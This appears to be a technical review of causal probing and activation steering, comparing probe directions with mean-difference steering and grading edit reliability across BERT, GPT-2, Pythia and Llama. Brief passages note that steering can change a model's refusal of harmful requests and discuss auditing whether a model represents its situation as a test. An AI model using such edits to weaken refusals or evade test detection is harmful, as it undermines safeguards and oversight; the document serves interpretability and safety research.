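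The reply is weaker against the charge of damage. The mixing in the table occurs without retraining, and a counterfactual edit based on the same probe has the same problem. Reflecting (1, 1) across that probe's boundary gives (−1, −1), which reverses the noun's number along with the subject's. Reflecting (3, −1) gives (1, −3), which the probe classifies as singular although the subject's number is still positive. Proof alone can't establish how often this happens in a real model, so Canby and colleagues used separate validation probes.

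### Why the best probe need not be the best steering direction

The earlier example with unequal noise showed that a probe's direction can differ from the mean difference. Correlated noise can even make that direction give weight to a number that the property doesn't change. Suppose that states with a property have a mean of (1, 0) and states without it have a mean of (0, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.9.

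The best linear probe has the direction Σ⁻¹d, the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Here that is (1, −0.9), about 42 degrees from the mean difference. The second number has the same average in both groups, so by itself it carries no information about the property. But it shares most of its noise with the first number, so subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first cancels much of that noise.

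For normal distributions with equal covariance, the AUROC depends only on the distance between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations of the score. Along the mean difference, that distance is 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Along (1, −0.9), the averages are still 1 apart, but the variance of the score falls from 1 to 0.19. The distance therefore rises to 1/√0.19, or about 2.3 standard deviations, and the AUROC rises to about 0.95.

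We can now use each vector to edit the average state without the property. Adding the mean difference gives (1, 0), the average state with the property. Adding the probe's direction gives (1, −0.9), which also lowers the second number, though the property never changes it. Among natural states that have the property and a first number of 1, the second number has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.44. The later layers therefore receive a second number about two standard deviations below the mean for such states.

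Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two vectors with a continuous family of directions, (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 the direction is the best probe, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference. In the example, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.45). They also note the known identity that multiplying the best probe's weights by the covariance matrix gives the mean difference, up to scale.

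None of this proves that the mean difference steers best, because that depends on how the later layers respond. If they read the property with the same weights as the best probe, adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction would raise their reading by 1.35, compared with 1 for the mean difference. The geometry shows only that reading and steering are different problems and may have different solutions. In the three chat models that Sadeghi and Becker tested, steering worked better when its direction was closer to the mean difference.

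### When a successful edit misleads

Even when an edit changes the output exactly as intended, there are three reasons to doubt that the researcher has found where the model keeps the property and how it uses it.

The edit may have opened a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then computes its output as 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the output is always x. Only the third number carries the signal to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

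Patching along a direction replaces a hidden state's component along that direction with the component from another input. The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines the two unused numbers. Patching along it from input 5 into input 1 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the edit did not change the third number, which normally carries the input.

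Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. When Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, the model correctly predicts "Mary" as the recipient. The researchers searched for a direction inside the feed-forward part of one layer that would make the model predict "John" instead. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7 percent. But part of the direction lay in dimensions that the layer's output matrix ignores. Without that part, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole feed-forward activation slightly increased the preference for "Mary".

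A direction in the hidden state after the same layer passed a similar test. Its effect was 140.7 percent, enough to reverse the preference, and 127.5 percent without the part that has no effect on the relevant later components. This is somewhat reassuring for causal probing, which usually edits hidden states between layers. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in that hidden state that left all later components unaffected, whereas the feed-forward output matrix discards at least three quarters of its input dimensions.

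Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test would also reject the true pathway in the small network. Removing the ignored part from the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and when the remainder is rescaled to that length, the output is 5, so the true pathway passes. The misleading direction passes too, because in a network with a single output, every direction that affects the output has the same remainder after rescaling. The small network therefore illustrates the problem but can't show whether the test detects it.

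Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components normally share this task, so shifting the preference by nearly half through one component is a large effect. They also report patches that changed the facts a larger model recalled, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches also stopped working without the ignored part, which makes the low percentage in GPT-2 less important. Wu and colleagues still object to the word "illusion" because they consider such pathways real facts about the network's geometry. Even if an auditor accepts this, a pathway that exists only under editing does not explain the unedited model.

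A second reason for doubt, which Sutter and colleagues emphasized in 2025, is that the mapping between hidden states and properties may be too flexible. If the mapping is unrestricted and the model gives every input a distinct hidden state, the mapping could work as a lookup table. It could identify the input from the hidden state, find the answer that a hypothesis about the model predicts after the edit, and supply a hidden state that produces that answer. The edit would then succeed every time, whatever the model was computing.

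Linear mappings are much more restricted, but a search for the direction with the largest effect on the output still has considerable freedom. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's feed-forward layer with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect than their original one, although random weights can't have learned anything about names. Testing on new inputs does not fully solve the problem, since their original misleading direction had also worked on unfamiliar names and sentence patterns.

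A better control is to repeat the whole search on a network with random weights and see whether it succeeds there too. Limiting the mapping to a few linear directions also helps, but misses properties that the model stores nonlinearly. Probe-based edits are less prone to this problem than edits from HDMI, which chooses them for their effect on the output.

Finally, an edit may produce a hidden state that no input would, a concern that Grant and colleagues raised in 2025. In the small network, natural states always have the form (x, 0, x), so only editing can produce (3, 2, 1). The later layers were not trained on such states, so a change in output may be a malfunction rather than evidence about normal processing. Canby and colleagues note that a counterfactual edit at least has a natural counterpart, since one can replace "boy" with "boys" in the sentence. Concept removal has no natural counterpart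 because every English noun has number, which also makes removal hard to grade with validation probes.

An edit that satisfies the erasure theorem can still break a model. In early experiments with concept scrubbing, LEACE made the hidden states of some models grow until the output was no longer a valid number. The fix described in *LEACE* was to blend in some of SAL's projection whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance. The blend still satisfies the theorem.

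An unnatural state is a problem only if the later layers respond to the unnatural part. In the small network, changing only the first number or only the second creates a state that no input produces, but only the second change alters the output. One check is to compare the edited state and the model's behaviour after the edit with those from a run on the real counterpart sentence.

### Which claims causal evidence supports

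In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort claims about a model's internals. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from hidden states | Refusal is readable at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
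| Editing the hidden states changes the refusal rate | Editing here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work against new attacks |
| For one prompt that got past the refusals, an edit would have caused a refusal | The edit would have worked in this run | The same edit works on other prompts |

Most causal probing experiments show that an edit is sufficient to change the output on average, but the model may normally reach the same output by another route. Joshi and colleagues therefore call a successful steering vector a "control handle". Saying that the model represents a concept such as honesty along that vector is a stronger claim, because the vector may mix several concepts or change the output through a shortcut that the model does not normally use.

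They consider claims about individual prompts especially hard to verify. This needs some qualification for language models, since a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the edit and compare the results. The comparison shows what happens when one list of numbers replaces another, but it remains uncertain whether the replacement changed the model's recognition of harm and nothing else.

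Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They judged a claim's strength partly by its verbs, such as "encodes", so some of these claims may just be loosely worded. For the stronger reading of a claim about a steering vector, they ask for evidence that the vector works on other kinds of input, that its effect is specific, and ideally that it combines with the model's other computations in the way the proposed explanation predicts.

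## Experiments that grade edits with separate probes

It is hard to measure how often an edit removes too little or changes too much in a real model, because nobody can look up whether BERT has recorded the subject as singular or plural in a hidden state. Canby and colleagues estimate this with validation probes, which they train separately from the probe used to make the edit and use only for grading. One validation probe predicts the number of the subject, which the edit should change. Another predicts the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys" in "the boy with the keys"), which the edit should leave unchanged.

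### Completeness, selectivity and the reliability score

A validation probe gives a probability for each value of its property, such as 0.9 for singular and 0.1 for plural. Canby and colleagues treat these probabilities as a measure of how strongly the hidden state encodes each value. To compare two readings they use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

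δ(P, Q) = ½ × (sum over all values of |P − Q|)

For the readings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), the distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Identical readings have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 1.

The goal of a counterfactual edit is a reading with all its probability on the new value:

completeness = 1 − δ(reading after the edit, goal)

Completeness equals the probability that the probe assigns to the new value. If an edit is meant to change singular to plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9.

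For concept removal, the goal is a reading that favours no value. If the property has k values, the formula is:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(reading after the edit, uniform reading)

A probe's output over k classes can be at most (k − 1)/k from uniform, so multiplying the distance by k/(k − 1) gives a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that after an edit meant to remove grammatical number, a probe gives singular a probability of 0.8 and plural 0.2. The distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.3 and the factor is 2, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

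Selectivity compares the other probe's readings before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(reading after, reading before)/m

Here m is the largest distance from the earlier reading that any edit could produce. If the probe for "keys" read (0.1, 0.9) before the edit and reads (0.3, 0.7) after it, the distance is 0.2. The worst edit would have moved the reading to (1, 0), a distance of 0.9. Selectivity is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. Canby and colleagues average both scores over all test sentences, then combine them as a harmonic mean:

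reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average would be. At its best setting in BERT's last layer, FGSM had a completeness of 0.8923 and a selectivity of 0.3994, which gives a reliability of 0.5518, compared with an ordinary average of 0.65. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to 0, although its ordinary average would be about 0.5.

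The score treats both kinds of failure as equally bad. An edit with the two figures swapped would still score 0.5518, but it would mostly fail to change the subject's number and would do little damage elsewhere. FGSM's edit could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses the subject's number, because the edit could change the output by altering a different property. The swapped edit could lead to the opposite mistake, because it could leave the output unchanged even though the model uses the subject's number.

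### Results across five models

The test sentences come from LGD, a collection of more than a million Wikipedia sentences. Canby and colleagues kept those for which BERT's vocabulary includes both forms of the verb. They used 40 percent of the data to train the probes that make the edits, another 40 percent for the validation probes, and the last 20 percent, about 305,000 sentences, for testing. About 83 percent of sentences have no second noun before the gap, so selectivity is measured on the other 50,000 or so test sentences.

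Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on a subsample in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns are independent, so that the probe for one noun would not rely on the other. In the last layer, the probes correctly identified the subject's number 97.3 percent of the time and the other noun's number 94.4 percent of the time.

The table gives reliability in the last layer of BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. Each score comes from the strength setting at which that method was most reliable. Canby and colleagues ran only three methods on the two larger Pythia models to save computing time.

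| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| R-LACE (linear removal) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep (linear counterfactual) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM (nonlinear counterfactual) | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD (nonlinear counterfactual) | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
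| AutoAttack (nonlinear counterfactual) | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

AlterRep performs far better than every other method on BERT. On the other four models, the gradient-based edits are clearly the best, and on the two larger Pythia models AlterRep is the worst of the three methods tested. Its results on BERT would therefore have been a poor reason to choose it for Pythia.

This also explains why two versions of the paper reach different conclusions. The February 2025 preprint covered only BERT, and in its abstract Canby and colleagues reported that nonlinear edits were more reliable in early and middle layers and linear ones in later layers. In the December 2025 abstract, they wrote that nonlinear edits are "almost always more reliable". BERT's scores in the last layer did not change between the versions, but Canby and colleagues added GPT-2 and the Pythia models, in which gradient-based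 edits beat every linear method in every layer. They wrote "almost" because AlterRep still leads in BERT's layers 10 to 12.

The same revision also dropped the February abstract's claim that concept removal was far less reliable than counterfactual edits. That was true of BERT, but INLP, a removal method, beats the counterfactual method AlterRep on all three Pythia models, and R-LACE, the other removal method, beats AlterRep on GPT-2. Both removal methods still do worse than the gradient-based edits.

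It is less clear why linear edits do better in some layers than in others. Canby and colleagues suggest that models may store subject number nonlinearly in their middle layers, then make it linearly readable by the last layer, where the model has to choose a word. The Pythia-160M results fit this idea, since all the linear methods were much more reliable in the first and last layers than in between. But in GPT-2, INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in the last layer, which the idea does not explain.

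The main results use nonlinear validation probes, which might favour nonlinear edits. Canby and colleagues therefore repeated the layer-by-layer tests on BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. The methods ranked in much the same order, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's late layers shrank.

A separate validation probe does not fully guard against misleading results from gradient-based edits. These edits are adversarial attacks, and an attack on one classifier often fools others trained on similar data. Two probes trained on separate sentences can share a weakness, so the validation probe might register a change that has no effect on the model's output. Ruling this out requires checking the output itself.

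### Reliability and the model's answers

Canby and colleagues passed the edited last-layer states to the model's prediction step and counted how often the model still ranked the correct verb form above the incorrect one. For BERT, they subtracted this accuracy from the unedited accuracy of 98.62 percent to measure the loss. For most methods and settings, more reliable edits caused a greater loss of accuracy, and the counterfactual edits caused a total or nearly total loss.

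This is good evidence that the gradient-based edits do more than change the probes' predictions, at least in the last layer. If an edit merely scrambled the hidden state, the model would pick between the two verb forms at random and be right about half the time. To make nearly every answer wrong, an edit has to push the model systematically towards the other form.

The loss of accuracy follows completeness more closely than the reliability score. When Canby and colleagues raised ε beyond the most reliable settings for gradient-based edits in Pythia-160M, completeness was close to perfect, selectivity fell, and the model made more errors. A developer who chose the edit strength only by its effect on the output would therefore pick a setting that does more damage to the other noun's number. Canby and colleagues propose choosing the strength by the reliability score instead.

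Lost accuracy is less informative for comparing removal with counterfactual edits, because even a perfect removal should lower accuracy less. Suppose BERT relies entirely on subject number and an edit erases it. If BERT then picks between singular and plural at random with equal probability, accuracy falls by about 49 points. If it always picks the singular form, it is still right for the 69.8 percent of test sentences with singular subjects, and accuracy falls by only 29 points. A perfect counterfactual edit would make almost every answer wrong, lowering accuracy by nearly 99 points. Part of the gap between the two families therefore comes from what they are designed to do.

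All of this evidence about outputs comes from edits to the last layer. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that editing earlier layers might have given different results. A safety researcher who edits a middle layer would have high reliability scores for gradient-based methods, but no matching evidence that the edits change the model's answer.

### HDMI's scores

Khorasani and colleagues used the same three scores to test HDMI, which edits the hidden state without a probe to favour one given word over another. They edited the last layer of two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The results on the LGD sentences were as follows.

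| Edit | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
| FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |
| PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.609 |

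HDMI has the best reliability on both models. (A table in the paper's supplement gives PGD the same scores on Pythia-70M as on Llama, to four decimal places, which is probably a copying error.) HDMI normally raises the score of the new word and lowers the score of the old one. When Khorasani and colleagues only raised the new word's score in an ablation on Llama, completeness fell from 0.941 to 0.741, while selectivity hardly changed.

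HDMI's lead over the gradient-based edits may be partly due to how Khorasani and colleagues set up the comparison. FGSM scores 0.610 in their test on Pythia-70M, but Canby and colleagues measured between 0.920 and 0.951 on three larger Pythia models with sentences from the same collection. Model size could account for some of this difference, and so could the choice of ε. Of the 29 values that Canby and colleagues tried, 22 were below 0.5, the smallest of the three values that Khorasani and colleagues tried (0.5, 1 and 10). On some tasks with Pythia-70M, the probes behind the competing edits were also only about 70 percent accurate until Khorasani and colleagues gave them more training data.

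It is also unclear what HDMI's completeness measures. HDMI optimises the same words that the task tests, and Khorasani and colleagues grade it only with validation probes. These probes may not be an independent test, because the last layer's hidden state mainly serves to predict the next word, and the form of the coming verb almost always matches the number of the subject. A probe trained to predict "plural subject" from these states could instead be detecting that the next word is *lock*, and HDMI would then pass because it changed the next word.

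Sentences whose verb does not show number would provide a stricter test. In "the boys slept" and "the boy slept", the next word is the same, so a probe that still tells them apart must be using something other than the next word. The LGD experiments have no such sentences, because every test verb needs a singular and a plural form. The same doubt applies to Canby and colleagues' last-layer scores, though less strongly, since the edits they tested do not target particular words.

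Khorasani and colleagues also ran HDMI on CausalGym, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one property. For example, "John walked because" leads to "he", and "Jane walked because" leads to "she". HDMI scored above 0.9 on most tasks. It did much worse on one Llama task about sentences in which a word like "who" stands for a phrase missing later on. Completeness was perfect there, but selectivity was 0.465 and reliability 0.635, while FGSM reached 0.958.

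Some of the high scores on CausalGym mean little, because the selectivity test was weak. Khorasani and colleagues chose the type of the most recent preposition among the last 12 tokens as the property that edits should leave unchanged. The example about John and Jane has no preposition. If no other example in that task has one either, the validation probe has only one answer to learn, and no edit can change its prediction. All four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both models, which is consistent with this explanation.

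When selectivity is fixed at 1, even a useless edit gets a fairly high reliability score. The CausalGym tests are balanced, with as many edits from male to female as from female to male. An edit that turned every state into "male" would be right half the time, so its completeness would be 0.5 and its reliability 0.67. AlterRep has these scores on the gender task with Pythia-70M. It may have failed in this way or left the probe undecided every time, and the averages would be the same either way. A reliability score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a simple baseline on the same task.

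### When a probe grades its own edit

Validation probes are at least separate from the edit. When the same probe both sets and grades an edit, a perfect score may follow from arithmetic alone. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *RAPTOR*. They train a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights, scale its weights to length 1, and add the resulting vector to the hidden state. A formula sets the strength of the edit to the smallest addition needed for the probe to reach a chosen probability, here 0.9999 for adding a property and 0.0001 for removing one. An edit counts as a success if the same probe then gives a probability at least that extreme.

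The two-number example from earlier shows why such an edit can hardly fail. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and no bias, the probe's result for the state (2, 1) is 2, which a logistic probe converts to a probability of 0.88. A probability of 0.9999 requires a result of 9.21. The formula therefore adds 7.21 times the weight vector, which gives the state (6.33, 6.77) and a result of 9.21. The edit succeeds whatever the model does with the new state, even if the model ignores this direction completely.

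Gao and colleagues report a success rate of 100 percent in all eight of their settings, which covered factual truth, hate speech, sarcasm and film reviews, with edits in both directions. Edit strength is a better indicator of how difficult the edits were. The median strength ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across settings, but the largest single edit had a strength of 249, and an edit that strong is more likely to produce an unnatural hidden state.

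Gao and colleagues say that success on the probe does not guarantee good text, and they ran a separate test. They steered a model's answers to 100 neutral prompts about films, three times each, and had another language model rate the answers without knowing which method had produced them. The same approach that had perfect success on the probe raised the strength of the intended sentiment only a little, from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. A competing way of finding the direction, with the same rule for setting the strength, reached 2.14.

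Even these ratings may overstate how well the method works, because they cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which the judge considered the outputs valid under every condition. If steering caused some of the invalid outputs, the ratings leave out part of the damage it did. The judge's rating for "overall steering success" also barely distinguishes steered text (6.05) from unsteered text (5.61).

The comparison also left out the mean difference, which Sadeghi and Becker's experiments suggest is the stronger candidate for steering. Gao and colleagues did test it as a probe, and averaged over layers it was about 7 percentage points less accurate than their own method. But its direction was more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training examples, the mean differences had a typical cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for their method. Neither accuracy nor stability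 shows which direction would have changed the text more.

### Removed properties have no natural example

Validation probes are harder to trust for concept removal than for counterfactual edits. A probe trained on singular and plural subjects has many training examples like the states a counterfactual edit is meant to produce. But none of those examples lack grammatical number, so nothing in its training makes it output (0.5, 0.5) when that information is missing.

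Suppose a logistic validation probe has weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of 1, and an edit removes exactly the direction of those weights from every hidden state. The weighted sum is now 0 for every state, so the bias alone determines the output, and the probe gives every sentence 0.73 for plural and 0.27 for singular. The edit has removed everything this probe can read, but its completeness is only 0.54.

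Canby and colleagues defend the uniform goal by arguing that a frozen model cannot adapt to the edited states. If a state no longer encodes a number, they say, the probe should assign both values equal probability. This is a reasonable description of a perfect reading, but a real probe may not produce one.

INLP's score of 0.106 on GPT-2 has at least two possible explanations. Removal methods usually had much higher selectivity than completeness in these tests. If that was also true here, completeness must have been between about 0.06 and 0.11, so the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of around 95 percent on average. INLP may have left most of the information in place, but the score would be the same if the probe now confidently answered "singular" for every sentence. Separate averages for singular and plural subjects would show which happened.

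An edit can also pass this test without removing the information. If it shrinks the part of the state along the probe's weights to 1 percent of its size, a result of 2 becomes 0.02. A probe without a bias then gives probabilities of (0.505, 0.495), and completeness is 0.99. Yet a new probe with weights 100 times larger would recover the subject's number perfectly. Whether the model can still use that information depends on how sensitive its later layers are, which neither probe measures. Training a new probe on the edited states is a useful second check because it catches this failure and would also pass the edit in the previous example.

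### Properties that nobody measured

A selectivity score covers only the properties for which someone has trained a validation probe. In the subject-verb experiments, the only such property is the grammatical number of one other noun. An edit with a selectivity of 1 could still have changed the tense of the sentence or the model's representation of what the boy is doing to the door. The task accuracy test would not reveal such damage either, because it only compares two forms of the same verb. The edit would count as a success as long as "lock" scored higher than "locks", even if an unrelated word scored higher than both.

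In one sample from Gao and colleagues, a model without steering summarised a film as a well-crafted drama with strong performances and a predictable plot. After an edit towards negative sentiment, it wrote, "A mediocre thriller with overused tropes and subpar special effects." The sentiment changed as intended, but the genre also changed and the mention of special effects is new. A sentiment probe would detect only the change in sentiment.

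The formulas average the selectivity scores of any number of other properties, and adding more would help. But each one needs labelled data and its own probe, and somebody has to think of it beforehand. Averaging can also hide a serious failure. An edit that leaves nine properties untouched and completely reverses a tenth still has a selectivity of 0.9. In safety work, that tenth property might be the model's willingness to refuse harmful requests, which changed when Zou and colleagues steered a model towards happiness.

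### Counterfactual texts as a reference

An edit can also be graded by comparing its effect with what the unedited model does on the real counterpart sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy". This comparison doesn't depend on probes, so an edit can't get a better grade because a probe missed something. It also covers properties that nobody thought to measure. *LIBERTy*, a 2026 benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, uses counterfactual texts of this kind as its reference.

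Such texts were available in one of the experiments above, since every CausalGym pair contains both versions of the sentence. But Khorasani and colleagues graded their edits only with probes. Comparing each edited state with the state from the other version would have helped show whether HDMI changed the recorded gender or just the next word.

Canby and colleagues consider it an advantage that causal probing does not need matched pairs, which are often difficult or impossible to write. Matched pairs cannot be used to grade the complete removal of a property, because it has no counterpart in natural text. Pairs can also differ in more than the intended property. Replacing "John" with "Jane" changes the gender, but it also changes the name and whatever the model associates with it. The problem is greater for properties that interest safety researchers, such as whether a model represents its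 situation as a test. To write the matching text, a researcher would have to know which details of the prompt reveal the test, and the purpose of the audit may be to find those details.

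## Experiments that compare what a probe reads with what the model does

Evidence of a gap between what a probe reads and what a model does dates from experiments on BERT in 2020 and now covers models with up to 235 billion parameters. There is fairly good evidence that the direction that reads a property best is usually not the one that steers it best. It is much harder to show that a model ignores a property that a probe can read, because an edit can fail to change the model's behavior for many other reasons.

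### Removing linguistic properties from BERT

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove six linguistic properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their main experiment the input included the word itself, so the unedited model was right 94 percent of the time. All figures below except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
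|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that a probe can read but the model doesn't measurably use. Probes found them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, yet removing them slightly improved word prediction. Syntactic role had the least accurate probe, but removing it hurt word prediction the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero. With so few properties, only a very strong correlation could have reached statistical significance, so these results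 are more useful as counterexamples than as proof that the two are unrelated.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information about phrase boundaries. But even the result for these boundaries depends on whether the word is masked. When they masked it, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3.

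For part of speech, the kinds of errors are more convincing evidence than the size of the drop in accuracy. In the masked test, accuracy fell from 78 to 4 percent for conjunctions and from 82 to 17 percent for determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent for nouns. The edited model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". In the 12,700 cases where the right answer was a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after. A model that has lost part-of-speech information should make errors like these, and general damage to the hidden state would not explain them as well.

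### How much of the damage was specific

The drop for syntactic role is weak evidence, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions caused almost the same drop, so only about 5 of the 87 points lost can count as evidence about syntactic role in particular.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the unmasked experiment for three of the properties and found a worse problem. INLP now needed more than 760 projections each for syntactic role and detailed part of speech. Word accuracy for these two properties was 8.7 and 14.6 percent respectively after INLP, but random removals did more damage, leaving it below 5 percent for both. Only broad part of speech passed the test, with word accuracy of 73.0 percent after INLP and 90.2 percent after random removal.

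They then tried mean projection and LEACE, which needed to remove at most 45 directions. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94 percent, so a larger drop from either method is much better evidence that the property itself matters.

| Property removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 8.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
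| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

All three properties now pass the random-direction test, but the estimate of how much BERT relies on syntactic role falls from more than 80 points to 15 or 7. Syntactic role seemed to matter most with INLP, but detailed part of speech seems to matter most with the other two methods. Elazar and colleagues had warned against ranking properties this way, because INLP removes a different number of directions for each.

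The smaller estimates could be too low, because the guarantee in *LEACE* does not cover nonlinear traces, which INLP may have destroyed along with everything else. The second control, which gives the correct labels back and retrains the last step, favours the newer methods. Accuracy for syntactic role rose to about 97 percent after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87 percent after INLP. (It can exceed the original 94 percent because the labels are extra information. Elazar and colleagues gained 3 to 4 points by adding them to unedited states.)

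### Readable in every layer, important in some

Elazar and colleagues also removed information about broad part of speech from one layer at a time. In the unmasked setting, probes could read this property with more than 80 percent accuracy in every layer, but removing it had by far the largest effect in layer 11 of 12, where word accuracy fell by 41 points. In the masked setting, removing it had the largest effects around layer 3 and in layer 12. Probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network, so someone who used probe accuracy to choose where to edit would have missed layer 3.

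Later layers can rebuild what an edit removes, so these results do not quite show where BERT uses part of speech. In the unmasked setting, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers made probes on later layers only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, while removing it from a higher layer made them 17 to 46 points less accurate. Layer 11 has only one layer after it to rebuild the information, so the large effect of removing it there may come partly from the layer's position. Similarly, the small effect of an early removal does not show that the early layers ignore part of speech.

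### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Almost any steering direction will change something if the push is strong enough, so a fair comparison between directions has to account for this. To hold the side effect constant, Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each direction so that it changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same small average amount on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

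The experiments covered 14 directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, ranging from one that relies heavily on the noise within each class to the plain mean difference. The two properties were truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the data came from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the steering effect was the increase in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the data came from Yelp reviews, and the effect was the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

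The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference had 0.60 to 0.89. The best directions for steering were always closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. On truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's effect.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference in 59 of them. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't increase truthfulness. The two sets of near-best directions didn't overlap in 55 of the 59 cases, although the criterion allows them to.

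However, the mean difference is not always the best steering direction. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between them steered 27 to 56 percent better. Much of this advantage came from a mismatch in the texts, because the probe read up to 120 words of a review while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56 to 31 percent in Qwen. Even then, the best probe was not the best steering direction in any model.

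These effects are changes in probability, and a model can give the true answer a higher probability without choosing it. In a second experiment, Sadeghi and Becker counted the models' answers to 4,000 trivia questions while steering towards "unknown". They separated wrong answers that varied from one sample to the next from those that the model kept repeating. Steering along the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" responses for the varying answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, but by only 2 to 5 points for the repeated answers. Random directions with the same side effect raised the rate for the varying answers by 1 to 9 points.

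In this experiment the probe steered nearly as well as the mean difference, with gains of 32, 28 and 18 points. One possible reason is that the training labels came from the model's own answers. Most of the "unknown" examples were questions the model declined to answer, so the probe learned to predict the behaviour that steering was meant to produce. A probe for whether a statement is true has no such direct link to what the model will write.

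### A perfect probe with little control

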